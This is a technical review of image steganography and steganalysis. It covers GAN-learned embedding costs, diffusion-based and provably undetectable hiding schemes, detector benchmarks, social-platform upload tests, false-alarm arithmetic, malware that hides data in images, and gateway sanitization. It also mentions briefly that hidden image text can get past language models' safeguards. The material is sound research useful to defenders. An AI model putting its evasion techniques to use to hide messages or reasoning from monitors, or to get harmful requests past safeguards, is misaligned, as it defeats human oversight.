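ASDL-GAN was harder to detect than HILL for Xu-Net, the network it had trained against, and for Yedroudj-Net. It was easier to detect than HILL for SRM, which relies on hand-designed statistics, and for SRNet and CovNet, the two strongest detectors. Testing with Xu-Net alone would have made it look like an improvement on HILL. UT-GAN was the first to be harder to detect than HILL for all five detectors.

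SRNet's error rate on Steg-GMAN images at 0.4 bpp is close to its 27.2% error rate on HILL images at 0.2 bpp, so a sender using Steg-GMAN can hide nearly twice as much at about the same risk of detection. That risk is still high, because SRNet classifies about 74% of images correctly.

### Hiding in the variation of diffusion images

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFDL*, use AI-generated pictures as covers, since people now share so many that one more attracts little attention. Their method exploits how text-to-image diffusion models respond to small changes in their settings. One setting, the guidance scale, controls how closely the picture follows the written prompt. Raising it from 7.5000 to 7.5001 in Stable Diffusion, with everything else the same, gave a picture that looked identical. The pixels of pictures made at slightly different settings differed mainly in textured areas,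 where steganographers also prefer to make changes. If Alice's changes resemble these differences, her stego image could pass for the same picture made at a slightly different setting.

GIFDL trains with a cover image and ten such variants. The generator is trained against two discriminators, one that compares the stego image with the cover and another that compares it with a randomly chosen variant. Even a tiny adjustment sometimes produces a visibly different picture, so Wang and colleagues replace any variant that differs too much from the cover. Without this filter, the variants barely helped, because the generator learned to make changes in smooth areas where the cover and the variant differed in content.

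Three detectors, tested at four payloads, had an average error rate 3.3 percentage points higher against GIFDL than against Steg-GMAN. At 0.4 bits per pixel, for example, CovNet misclassified 29.4% of images with GIFDL and 27.1% with Steg-GMAN.

The covers in these tests came from Stable Diffusion, as did the training images. On pictures from Midjourney, a different generator, SRM's error was 26.3% for GIFDL and 26.6% for HILL, although GIFDL kept a clear lead against the other two detectors. Steg-GMAN, trained on the same Stable Diffusion pictures, did worse than HILL against two of the three. Learned costs can therefore lose their advantage over HILL, whose formula requires no training images, when Alice changes her source of images.

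### Why a stronger discriminator may not help

A strong discriminator can hinder UT-GAN's training. The generator learns by fooling the discriminator, but UT-GAN's loss, like the original GAN objective, gives it little to learn from when the discriminator is confident. When the discriminator assigns 99.9% probability to the right answer, the signal it sends back is only 1/500 as strong as when it assigns 50%. Wang and colleagues write that using Yedroudj-Net as the discriminator can make training fail for this reason, which is why earlier methods used the weaker Xu-Net.

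Steg-GMAN's rule of updating only the weakest steganalyser keeps the contest more even, but according to Wang and colleagues, its experiments still gave worse results with three steganalysers than with two. They ran into the same problem with GIFDL. Telling a stego image from a variant is easier than telling it from the cover, and when they used identical networks for the two tasks, the one with the easier task soon made almost no errors and the generator stopped learning from it. Using Xu-Net for the easier task and Yedroudj-Net for the harder one raised the detection error of all three test detectors by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

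A strong discriminator also represents only some of the ways in which Eve might look for a message. Before GANs existed, Holub and colleagues warned that embedding costs tuned against one statistical model of images can make a message easier to detect when Eve uses statistics that the model leaves out. One response is to keep training new detectors. *Backpack* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2022) does this in rounds for JPEG images. Xu-Net's error began at 7.5% with a hand-written cost rule, and after seven rounds a newly trained Xu-Net had an error of 47.6%, close to guessing. An earlier adversarial method, ADV-EMB, reached 22%. However, Luo reports that Backpack performs poorly when the images come from a different source.

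Some of the largest gains have come from giving Alice more information about the cover. In a JPEG image, a change that moves a rounded number back towards its original value does less damage than one that moves it further away. In *JPEG Steganography with Embedding Cost Learning and Side-Information Estimation*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the rounding errors, then lowered the embedding cost of changes towards the original values. In one test, GAN-learned costs alone raised the detection error by 2.6 points over J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD. Using the estimated rounding errors as well raised it by another 11.3 points.

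Diffusion images offer a similar advantage. An earlier hand-written rule, volatility cost, fits a bell curve to each pixel's values across the variants of a picture and assigns a low cost to a change if the new value is likely under that curve. Wang and colleagues mixed these costs with Steg-GMAN's, giving the volatility costs a weight of only 15%. At 0.4 bpp, the average error of the three detectors rose from 28.4% to 37.2%, well above the 31.3% for GIFDL alone. Adding the rule to GIFDL raised the error to 40.5%. This is probably because the rule measures how each picture varies, while GIFDL's generator receives only the cover and has to infer the variation from its training. Training against a discriminator can teach a generator which changes are detectable, but it doesn't supply the image before compression or the other variants of the picture.

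Researchers can also use a strong detector without its gradient. Wu and Wang had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the code of HILL, WOW and S-UNIWARD. They gave each new program a rough score using pre-trained copies of SRNet, then tested each promising one with a new SRNet trained on the images it produced. The best programs became starting points for the next round. Because the search used only the detector's error rate, a confident detector could not stall it the way it stalls a GAN.

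At 0.4 bpp, SRNet's detection error rose from 15.7% to 16.5% for HILL and from 10.5% to 13.9% for WOW. The improved HILL differs from the original only in its last step, which replaces the plain 15 by 15 average with a 25 by 25 average that gives nearby pixels more weight. Wang, Yi and Wu (2026), in *Code-Level Cost Function Generation for Spatial Image Steganography*, then gave the model access to 228 steganography papers and notes on its own earlier successes, which raised the error for HILL to 20.4%.

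That is a gain of 4.6 points over HILL, compared with 8.8 for Steg-GMAN in Luo's tests. The two figures come from different experiments, and neither language-model paper tests its programs against GAN-learned costs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well find better rules. The method also produces short formulas that a person can read and check, whereas a GAN's cost rule is spread across its generator's weights.

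## Detecting hidden messages, in the laboratory and on real platforms, 2015 to 2026

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests that favour Eve. Her detector had trained on thousands of images with the same hiding method and payload as the test images, taken from a similar collection of photographs. A platform that screens its users' uploads doesn't know the method, the payload or the source of the photographs in advance. Between 2015 and 2026, detectors improved a great deal in the laboratory but much less outside it.

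### Removing the picture to find the message

An ordinary image classifier should give two photographs of a dog the same label however grainy they are, so it smooths and shrinks the image until mainly large shapes remain. A steganalyser instead has to examine the noise, whatever the photograph shows. *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph in which S-UNIWARD hid 0.4 bits per pixel by changing 7.65% of the pixels, typically by one brightness level each.

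Steganalysers therefore usually start with high-pass filters, which compare each pixel with its neighbours and discard whatever can be predicted from them. The well-known KB filter multiplies the pixels in a 3 by 3 block by the weights (−1, 2, −1), (2, −4, 2) and (−1, 2, −1), row by row, adds the results and divides by 4. The weights sum to zero, so a patch of even sky gives 0. A steady gradient and a straight vertical or horizontal edge also give 0. If Alice raises the middle pixel by 1, the result falls by 1, whatever the picture shows. That change stands out in sky but not in grass, where the filter already gives large and irregular values. HILL's filter has the same weights, so Alice and Eve can begin with the same measurement.

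Many image classifiers also pool early, replacing each small block of values with its average or maximum. Chaumont compares pooling followed by shrinking to denoising, which Eve wants to avoid. Steganalysis networks keep the image at full size through their first layers and mostly use averages when they pool.

The same design can find other faint changes. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) used a steganalyser to look for adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They also used steganographic embedding costs to make the alterations harder to detect, and concluded that steganography helped the attacker more than steganalysis helped the defender.

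### From rich models to the ALASKA contests

Before neural networks, experts chose which statistics to measure. SPAM, from 2010, computes 686 numbers for each image, and the spatial rich model (SRM), from 2012, computes 34,671. SRM applies many high-pass filters, rounds the results to a few values and counts how often each combination of neighbouring values occurs. An ensemble of simple classifiers then learns which counts a hidden message changes.

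A convolutional network learns its measurements and its decision rule together. Xu-Net (2016) put one fixed high-pass filter in front of a small network with about 50,000 adjustable weights. Ye-Net (2017) used 30 filters from SRM and clipped extreme values so that strong edges would not hide the message. Yedroudj-Net (2018) combined these ideas in a network of about 500,000 weights. SRNet, which appeared online later that year, learns all its filters and does not shrink the image until the eighth of its 12 blocks. Chaumont writes that SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs of cover and stego images and considerable skill to set up, while Yedroudj-Net can learn from about 4,000 pairs.

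Luo and colleagues say in their survey that Xu-Net was the first network to beat rich models. In the Steg-GMAN experiments, however, Xu-Net did slightly worse than the rich model SRM on HILL images, while Yedroudj-Net and SRNet did much better. Chaumont says networks clearly overtook rich models at the end of 2017, when Ye-Net appeared, and that date fits the Steg-GMAN results better.

Nearly all of this work used BOSS or similar collections, whose photographs had all gone through the same processing. The ALASKA contests introduced more realistic images. The ALASKA collection has 80,000 images from 479 camera sensors, according to *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026). The results of the first contest appeared in 2019, and the winners used a detector with a separate category for each hiding method.

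The second contest, in 2020, used colour JPEGs. Entrants took networks such as EfficientNet, which had already learned to recognise everyday objects in the ImageNet collection, and retrained them to find hidden messages. These networks beat SRNet, which upset some assumptions about design by showing that large-scale pretraining could make up for the lack of a purpose-built network. It still helped to keep the image at full size by having the first layer move across it one pixel at a time.

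More varied training images did not eliminate cover-source mismatch, which occurs when a detector is used on photographs unlike those it was trained on. Abecidan and colleagues measure its effect as "regret", the detector's error on the new images minus the error of a detector trained on images of that kind. Ordinary editing is enough to cause a mismatch. Denoising makes the noise in neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, while sharpening makes it move in opposite directions, and either pattern can disturb the statistics that a detector relies on.

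Eve can train on a broad mixture of sources or try to pick the training set closest to the images she suspects. With the second approach, even a slight error in the JPEG quality setting can substantially worsen detection. Abecidan and colleagues propose making a suitable training set instead. In their method, Eve measures the noise patterns in a small set of suspect images, without knowing which ones carry messages, and learns a 3 by 3 filter that gives other photographs the same patterns. She then hides messages in those photographs and trains on the results. They report substantial gains, but they assume that all the suspect images were processed the same way and that Eve knows how Alice hides her messages.

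### Why a larger image does not hold a proportionally larger message

Suppose Eve adds up a little evidence from each of the n pixels in an image. If Alice changes m of them, the total shifts in proportion to m. The total also varies by chance, even in an innocent image, but that variation grows only as √n. How detectable the message is therefore depends on m/√n. Under this square-root law, Alice can keep the risk constant only by increasing the number of changes in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels.

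An image of 256 by 256 pixels that carries 0.4 bits per pixel holds about 26,000 bits. An image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels is 256 times as large, but at the same risk of detection it can hold only about 16 times as much, or 420,000 bits, which is 0.025 bits per pixel. Alice can do slightly better than this, because a good code carries more bits per change when changes are rare. The law doesn't apply to a perfectly secure method, which leaves no evidence to add up.

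The same reasoning applies to a series of images. If Alice hides the same amount of data in every picture she posts, and Eve can combine the evidence from all of them, Eve will eventually detect her.

It also means that error rates at a fixed number of bits per pixel depend on image size. Chaumont cites a test in which SRNet misjudged 31.3% of images when HILL hid 0.1 bits per pixel in 256 by 256 pixel images, and notes that the error would be higher for 64 by 64 images. Luo and colleagues point out in their survey that Alice can send more images with less hidden in each, perhaps 0.01 bits per pixel or below, and say that current detectors cannot find such small payloads.

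### Training detectors on adversarial images

Adversarial training can produce a detector as a by-product, as Hayes and Danezis proposed with Eve. It can also supply difficult examples for training a separate detector. Zhang and Veeramachaneni report in *Enhancing Image Steganalysis with Adversarially Generated Examples* that training Ye-Net on images made by SteganoGAN improved its blind steganalysis, or detecting messages without knowledge of the exact hiding method.

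*CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) tests a method, later known as ADV-EMB, that starts with J-UNIWARD's embedding costs for a JPEG image and adjusts as few of them as possible to make a particular detector classify the result as a cover. The test used a version of Xu-Net for JPEGs as the detector and a payload of 0.4 bits per non-zero AC coefficient. AC coefficients are the numbers that store variation within each block of a JPEG.

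The detector had an error of 18.1% on ordinary J-UNIWARD images and 58.5% on the adversarial ones, which is worse than guessing. It missed 99.6% of the adversarial images. After training on 150,000 adversarial stego images and their covers, the same kind of network had an error of 25.8% on adversarial images. They were still harder to detect than ordinary ones, for which a comparably trained detector had an error of 18.7%. At the same risk of detection, Alice could hide about 0.1 bits per coefficient more with the adversarial method than with J-UNIWARD.

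Retraining helped much less with GFR, a rich model for JPEGs that the attack had not targeted, lowering its error only from 35.3% to 34.2%. Over five rounds, Alice attacked each newly trained detector. Each attack pushed the error back to about 60%, and each retraining lowered it again, to 23.2% in the last round. Alice's lasting advantage over J-UNIWARD shrank from about 7 percentage points to less than 5.

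Adversarial changes can also make Alice's images easier to detect. *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that adversarial stego images fooled detectors that had not trained on such images, but a detector that had trained on them found them easily. The attack had made the images differ more from covers. However, Luo and colleagues warn in their survey that this kind of training fails when Alice switches to a more sophisticated attack that the detector has not trained on.

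### SADBench: 12 hiding methods against eight detectors

The widest recent comparison is SADBench, which *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced to measure how well hiding and detection work when the message is harmful. Seven of its 12 methods hide a picture inside another picture, and five hide text. The hidden pictures were hateful memes, and the texts were harmful instructions of the kind used to test language models. The cover images were 7,200 photographs from ALASKA's second collection and the smaller, high-quality set DIV2K.

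Many of the text methods could not reliably recover the hidden message. CLPSTNet, the most reliable, recovered the exact text from ALASKA images 98.3% of the time, and SteganoGAN did so 79.1% of the time. HiDDeN, whose design suits short watermarks, never did. A single sentence can take thousands of bits, and one wrong bit prevents an exact match.

Sun and colleagues score the eight detectors by F1, which is twice the number of stego images caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 when half the images carry messages.

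The best detectors were close to perfect on the hiding methods and image sets they had trained on. StegNet and SiaStegNet averaged 0.996 and 0.997 on pictures hidden in ALASKA images, and 0.968 and 0.969 on hidden text. SRM averaged 0.796 on the pictures and 0.581 on the text. SteganoGAN was the hardest method to detect, with best scores of 0.886 on ALASKA and 0.904 on DIV2K. For every other method, at least one detector scored above 0.94 on both sets. DeepMIH's stego images were the closest to their covers, but SiaStegNet still scored 0.999 on them.

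These scores are weak evidence about the methods that steganographers consider safest. None of the 12 methods uses embedding costs with a ready-made code, as HILL and Steg-GMAN do. Hiding a full-size colour picture also takes 24 bits per pixel, 60 times the payload at which SRNet misjudged about a quarter of Steg-GMAN images. SRNet did badly in SADBench, classifying only 50.1% of images correctly for DeepMIH on ALASKA. Its training set may have been too small, since 70% of 7,200 photographs gives only about 5,000 pairs, a third of what Chaumont considers necessary.

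Changing the hiding method or the source of the covers often ruined detection. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Trained on | F1 on the same | Tested on | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | StegFormer | 0.98 | DS | 0.01 |
| StegNet | StegFormer | 0.98 | DeepMIH | 0.06 |
| StegNet | StegFormer | 0.98 | CRoSS | 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | 0.98 | SteganoGAN | 0.00 |
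| StegNet | DS in ALASKA images | 0.99 | DS in DIV2K images | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet in DIV2K images | 0.98 | CLPSTNet in ALASKA images | 0.03 |
| Xu-Net | CRoSS | 1.00 | HiNet | 0.88 |

An F1 of 0.01 means that StegNet caught no more than about 1% of the stego images. The failures did not depend on how conspicuous the hiding was. CRoSS, which uses a diffusion model, was among the easiest methods to detect when the detector had trained on it, yet StegNet missed almost all of its images after training on StegFormer. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had an average F1 of only 0.10 to 0.30.

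In the tests on unseen methods, each detector had trained on a single hiding method, while a real defender could train on all the public ones. Sun and colleagues reply that combining detectors would improve coverage, but new methods and unfamiliar images would still be a problem. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) also found that leading detectors had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on image collections they had not trained on. Its own detector, which also tries to reconstruct the hidden picture, classified at least 76.55% of images correctly across hiding networks with different designs, which is an improvement but still far below the laboratory scores.

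Hiding methods generalized better to new covers. When DeepMIH moved from one image set to the other, its stego images and recovered pictures were almost as good as before. Text was less robust, and CLPSTNet's rate of exact recovery fell from 98.3% to 37.9% on a different set of harmful instructions. But only 5.3% of the bits were wrong, so an error-correcting code might fix many of them.

Detecting hidden messages takes less computing time than hiding them. On one H100 graphics processor, most of the networks that hide pictures took 13.5 to 56.7 hours to train and DeepMIH took 153, while the detectors took 0.2 to 0.5 hours. Most detectors needed about 1.4 milliseconds to check an image, compared with roughly 3 to 60 milliseconds for most methods to hide a picture and almost 24 seconds for CRoSS. The gap is smaller for text, since CLPSTNet trained in 0.7 hours. Alice also needs to train a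 network only once, or not at all if somebody publishes a trained one.

### Uploading to X, Instagram and Facebook

Sun and colleagues also uploaded ten DeepMIH images containing harmless hidden pictures to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them again. X and Instagram did not compress the images further, and the hidden pictures came back intact. Facebook's compression destroyed the hidden pictures every time. Ten images per platform is a small sample, and a platform can change its processing at any time.

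Facebook's protection was also incomplete. After Sun and colleagues trained DeepMIH with a simulation of the platform's compression, the similarity between the original and recovered pictures rose from 9.8 to 20.9 decibels. The recovered pictures were still poor, since DeepMIH reaches about 47 decibels without compression. Sun and colleagues suggest that platforms could vary their compression at random, which would make it harder to simulate.

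A platform can therefore disrupt hidden messages without detecting them. In separate tests on DIV2K, none of the five methods recovered any text exactly after an image was resized or saved as a lower-quality JPEG. But every user's pictures lose some quality in the process.

### When almost every image is innocent

At 1.4 milliseconds per image, one processor would take about 16 days to check a billion uploads, so 17 processors could keep up with a billion a day. False alarms are a much bigger obstacle than computing time. Suppose that one image in 100,000 carries a message, and that a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a billion images, it would find 9,900 of the 10,000 with messages but also flag about 10 million without them, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

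For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. SADBench could not show that a detector is this reliable, because a fifth of its ALASKA photographs is only 1,440 covers. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could have a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and then only about one alarm in 200 would be right.

Checking the flagged images again with different detectors would help if the detectors made independent mistakes. With the same rates, about 9% of the alarms would be right after a second test and about 91% after a third. But most steganalysers examine the same kind of noise, so an unusual photograph that misleads one may well mislead others. Another reason for suspicion is often more useful. If investigators seize a collection in which one image in ten carries a message, 92% of the original detector's alarms are right. The same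 tool can therefore be useful in a criminal investigation and nearly useless for screening a whole platform, even before allowing for unfamiliar cameras and hiding methods. Chaumont suggests that the ultimate solution to such mismatches may be a detector that recognises unfamiliar images and gives no verdict on them.

### Malware that hides data in images

Criminals and spies hide data in pictures. Sun and colleagues cite a December 2018 report by the security company Trend Micro on malware that read its instructions from memes posted on Twitter. They also cite 2019 reports by Kaspersky and Trend Micro on espionage campaigns that hid malicious code in images, which made the malware's downloads look like ordinary web traffic. An American indictment of April 2019 concerned confidential business documents hidden in ordinary photographs to get them past a company's monitoring. Researchers have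 also shown that harmful requests hidden as text in images can get past language models' safeguards.

Sun and colleagues do not mention a GAN in any of the malware cases. Attackers have little need for one as long as the systems they must evade check where a file comes from and whether it looks like an image, but do not analyse the noise in its pixels.

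## Generated images as the hidden message, and proofs of undetectability, 2018 to 2026

From 2018, some steganographers used a generator to make a new image from the message instead of changing an existing one. Eve then has no original to compare it with, and in some cases Alice can prove that Eve cannot detect the message.

### The message as the generator's noise

Hu and colleagues (2018) used the message to set the normally random numbers that a GAN's generator turns into an image. They trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, to make 64 by 64 pixel images of faces or food from 100 numbers between −1 and 1. They trained a second network to recover the numbers from the image. Alice turns each group of three message bits into one number and runs the generator on the results. Bob uses the second network to recover the numbers and converts them back into the message.

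This gives 300 bits per image, of which the second network read about 94% correctly. Chaumont assumes an error-correcting code that uses 15 bits to carry 11, and estimates the usable payload at about 0.018 bits per pixel (bpp). That figure counts each pixel's red, green and blue values as three pixels. Counting each pixel once gives 220 bits in 4,096 pixels, or about 0.054 bpp. Each image therefore carries 27 bytes, enough for four or five words. Even this is optimistic, because if the errors fall at random, fewer than one image in 100 would arrive with the whole message correct.

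Chaumont has two other objections. The scheme has no secret key, so if the generator is public, Eve may be able to deduce that someone has used it to send messages. Detectors of synthetic images could also expose the channel in the long run, whatever the images contain.

Encryption largely answers the objection about the key. Encrypted bits look random to anyone who lacks the key. If Alice encrypts her message first and spreads the resulting numbers evenly over the range, the generator gets the same kind of input as it would from an innocent user. Eve can run the second network too, but she will get random-looking bits from every image, with or without a message.

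The small payload and the reading errors come partly from the GAN, which has few inputs and runs in only one direction. In *Secret-to-Image Reversible Transformation for Generative Steganography*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2022) replaced it with Glow, a reversible generator with as many inputs as the image has values. They draw the inputs from a bell curve and use the message to set their order, because setting the values directly would distort the curve and could reveal the message. They report payloads of up to 4 bits per pixel, read back with almost 100% accuracy.

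### Cachin's measure of security

Cachin defined security by how far the distribution of stego messages, P_S, diverges from that of covers, P_C. His measure is the relative entropy,

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. A system is ε-secure if this divergence is at most ε, and perfect security is the case where it is zero.

The value of ε limits how well Eve can detect stego messages, whatever method she uses. If she must never accuse an innocent sender, she will miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of them, which is 93% when ε = 0.1. But the divergences of independent images add up. If Alice sends 1,000 images with a divergence of 0.01 each, the total is 10, and her guaranteed chance of escaping detection falls to about one in 1,000. To stay protected however many images she sends, she needs a divergence of zero.

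Nobody knows P_C for photographs, so nobody can match it exactly. When the images come from a generator, a program defines P_C. Some generators build an image one value at a time and calculate the exact probability of every possible next value. Others, such as GANs and diffusion models, start from noise drawn from a distribution their designers chose. Alice can therefore reach zero in principle, as long as the innocent images come from the same generator.

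The sender still needs some assumptions about the source. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method for any source in which each item depends only on a limited number of earlier ones, even if its probabilities are unknown. It also proves that steganography faces basic computational limits when nothing is known about the source.

### Coupling a message to an image

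Suppose again that a generator produces only two images, A 70% of the time and B 30%. Alice wants to send one encrypted bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If she sent A for 0 and B for 1, each image would appear half the time, and Eve would eventually notice. Alice can avoid this with a coupling, which is a table of joint probabilities for the bit and the image whose totals match the distribution of each.

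| | Image A | Image B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, Alice always sends A. If it is 1, she sends B 60% of the time and A 40%. When Bob receives B, he knows that the bit is 1. When he receives A, the bit is 0 with probability 5/7, or about 71%.

In that case Alice sends a second image, using a new table that starts from Bob's updated probabilities. These are 71% and 29%, which almost match the generator's 70% and 30%. She can now send B every time the bit is 1, and A 98% of the time when it is 0. After at most two images, Bob reads the bit correctly 99% of the time. Each image Eve sees has a 70% chance of being A and a 30% chance of being B, just as it would from an innocent user.

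Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling. They also proved which couplings carry the most. Write H for entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The information that Bob gains about the message X from the image S is

H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S).

Encryption fixes the first term and perfect security fixes the second, so Alice should choose the table with the lowest joint entropy, H(X, S). This is called a minimum entropy coupling. The table above is one, and its first image conveys 0.40 bits on average. A table with 0.35 in both cells for A and 0.15 in both cells for B would be just as secure but convey no information.

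Finding the best table is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method for large tables, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest entropy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used an algorithm called iMEC, which splits the encrypted message into blocks of 10 to 20 bits. At each step, it couples the block Bob is least certain about with the generator's next pixel value, word or sound sample.

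In experiments, iMEC hid 80-bit messages in the output of the language model GPT-2, the speech model WaveRNN and Image Transformer, which generates 32-by-32-pixel images. The measured divergence from the models' ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding errors, while three earlier methods diverged many orders of magnitude more. With 20-bit blocks, iMEC also hid more data in the same amount of text, speech or image than those methods, but the coupling took about ten times as long as running the generator.

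*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) criticizes iMEC for being slow with large vocabularies and for occasional bit errors, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues put at fewer than one bit in a million. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) says the approximation also wastes some of the capacity.

The generator's randomness limits the payload of any such method. The speech model used by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues has 0.35 bits of entropy per sample, so 30 seconds of synthetic speech, or 720,000 samples, can hide at most about 32 kilobytes. They give the figure as 225 kilobytes, but probably meant kilobits.

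### Flipping signs in a diffusion model's noise

Diffusion models offer a simpler way to prove undetectability. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which turns 16,384 random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. With the same prompt and settings, the same numbers always give the same picture.

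Alice and Bob use their secret key to each produce the same list of numbers. Alice encrypts the message, then leaves a number unchanged to send a 1 and flips its sign to send a 0. To read the message, Bob runs the diffusion process backwards from the picture to recover approximate values for Alice's numbers, then compares their signs with those on his own list.

The proof relies on the symmetry of the bell curve. A value of 0.8 is exactly as likely as −0.8, so flipping signs according to an unrelated message leaves the distribution unchanged. Every later step is the same for innocent pictures, so the finished pictures have the same distribution too. Since the encryption and the random numbers both come from a short key, the guarantee holds only against opponents who cannot break the cryptography.

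Small changes to this method can make the hidden message detectable. Bauer and colleagues repeat each bit several times to guard against errors. If Alice set the signs directly instead of flipping random ones, the number of positive values would always be a multiple of the number of repeats, and Eve could check for that.

An earlier scheme by Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the random numbers with a few fixed values, such as √2, −√2 and 0. The pictures looked normal, and none of the steganalysers that Bauer and colleagues tried could detect the hidden messages, because they examined only the finished picture. But Eve can recover the numbers by running the diffusion process backwards, just as Bob does. Bauer and colleagues did this and counted how many of the recovered numbers fell into each of ten ranges. Using these counts, a simple classifier perfectly separated pictures with messages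 from those without. The same attack did no better than guessing against Bauer and colleagues' own scheme.

Bauer and colleagues' scheme is secure but not very reliable. Running the process backwards is inexact, and numbers near zero often come back with the wrong sign. They therefore skip values between −0.3 and 0.3 and repeat each bit six times, which leaves 2,087 bits per picture, about 260 bytes. They report a capacity of roughly 0.5 bits per pixel, but they divide by the model's internal 64 by 64 grid. The capacity is 0.008 bits per pixel of the finished picture. Only 91.5% of messages came through intact even when they saved the pictures as PNG files, which preserve every pixel. The share fell to 36% with JPEG at its default quality and to 3.4% after they cropped the picture by three pixels in each direction.

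### A scheme built to survive transmission

Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *No Prompt, No Leaks*, focus on recovering the message from damaged images. They hide a whole picture by using a reversible network to turn it into the starting noise for a diffusion model. Earlier schemes such as CRoSS steer the model with a written prompt, which Bob also needs, and a small error in the prompt can ruin the recovery. Cai and colleagues instead use visual features from a set of reference photographs, and Bob needs neither these nor a prompt.

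Bob again runs the diffusion process backwards. At each step, he estimates the previous state, runs the model forwards from that estimate and uses the mismatch to correct the estimate. Without this correction, small errors would build up. Cai and colleagues report more accurate recovery than earlier methods, including after real transmission.

Their evidence for security comes from experiments. Bauer and colleagues' proof doesn't apply because the starting noise comes from a trained network and may not follow the bell curve exactly. Eve could try the attack that broke Kim and colleagues' scheme. Recovery also requires no secret key, so anyone who obtains the trained networks could extract the hidden picture.

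### Whether AI images make good cover

The proofs for iMEC and for sign flipping compare Alice's images with other output from the same generator, so they don't show that her images would pass for photographs. They assume that Alice and Bob already share a key, and both need identical copies of the generator and its settings. Bob also needs an unaltered copy of Alice's file to read the message, but the message stays hidden even if the file is altered on the way. Cachin's analysis shows that processing covers and stego messages in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart, so compressing both may destroy a message but cannot make it easier to detect.

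Bauer and colleagues argue that AI images are now so common online that recognising one is not in itself a sign of a hidden message. GIFDL relies on the same argument, which holds up well against mass screening. Suppose one upload in ten is AI-generated and one in 100,000 carries a message, always in an AI image. If Eve ignores all the photographs, one in 10,000 of the remaining images carries a message.

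But Eve may be able to narrow the search further. Bauer and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and Alice would want to post the result as a PNG. If only one upload in 10,000 is a PNG made with that version, then one in ten of those carries a message, and Eve has a list worth investigating. Alice can't just switch to the most popular generator, because she needs one that lets her set the noise, which an online service that returns only finished pictures doesn't.

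Alice's posting habits can also expose her. Cachin extends his definition to outside circumstances that everyone knows, such as the news or the weather, and requires stego messages to match innocent ones under the same circumstances. An account that has only shared holiday photographs would fail this test if it posted a long series of generated images of churches, even if each image were a perfect sample of the generator's output. Bauer and colleagues do not model the subject of the posts or the user's behaviour. The popularity of AI images therefore gives Alice much less protection from someone who is already watching her.

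### Cleaning every image at the gateway

Even if Eve cannot detect a message, she can still destroy it, as Facebook's compression did. Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, propose cleaning every image that enters a network, without first deciding which are suspicious. They aim to stop malware that receives code or instructions in generated pictures.

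The method adds a little noise to the image and uses an ordinary diffusion model to estimate how to remove it. It then calculates which small change would most disrupt that estimate, makes the change and removes the noise. Bob's decoder relies on a similar calculation, so the change should disrupt it too. One version treats the red, green and blue values separately, while another changes them together to avoid coloured specks.

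Frants and Agaian tested the method on 64 images from Pulsar, a scheme that hides messages in the noise added during the diffusion steps and uses error correction. In the table, LPIPS measures how different the cleaned image looks from the original, where 0 means no difference.

| Treatment | Failed messages | LPIPS | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0 | 0.3 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 0.0028 | 1.8 ms |
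| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 0.0126 | 1.7 ms |
| Noise added and removed, no targeted change | 7.8% | 0.0008 | 27.7 ms |
| Targeted change, colours separate | 100% | 0.0048 | 82.8 ms |
| Targeted change, colours together | 98.4% | 0.0022 | 82.9 ms |

Most of the effect came from the targeted change, since adding and removing noise without it stopped few messages. But ordinary JPEG compression at quality 70 also stopped every message, took a fiftieth of the time, and still changed images only slightly. At a billion uploads a day, the targeted method would need about 960 graphics processors.

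The test also favoured the defender. The cleaning used the same diffusion model as the sender, which may not be possible at a real gateway. Frants and Agaian counted a message as received if no more than 48% of its bits were wrong. Even without cleaning, an average of 28.8% were wrong, so the 8,192-byte payload was probably too large for the channel. A shorter message with stronger error correction might survive treatments that stopped this one.

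Cleaning has a large advantage over detection for an organisation that mainly wants to keep malware out, because it raises no false alarms. But the defender never learns who was sending messages.

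## Generators as tools of attack: faces, passwords, malware, fingerprints and medical scans, 2017 to 2022

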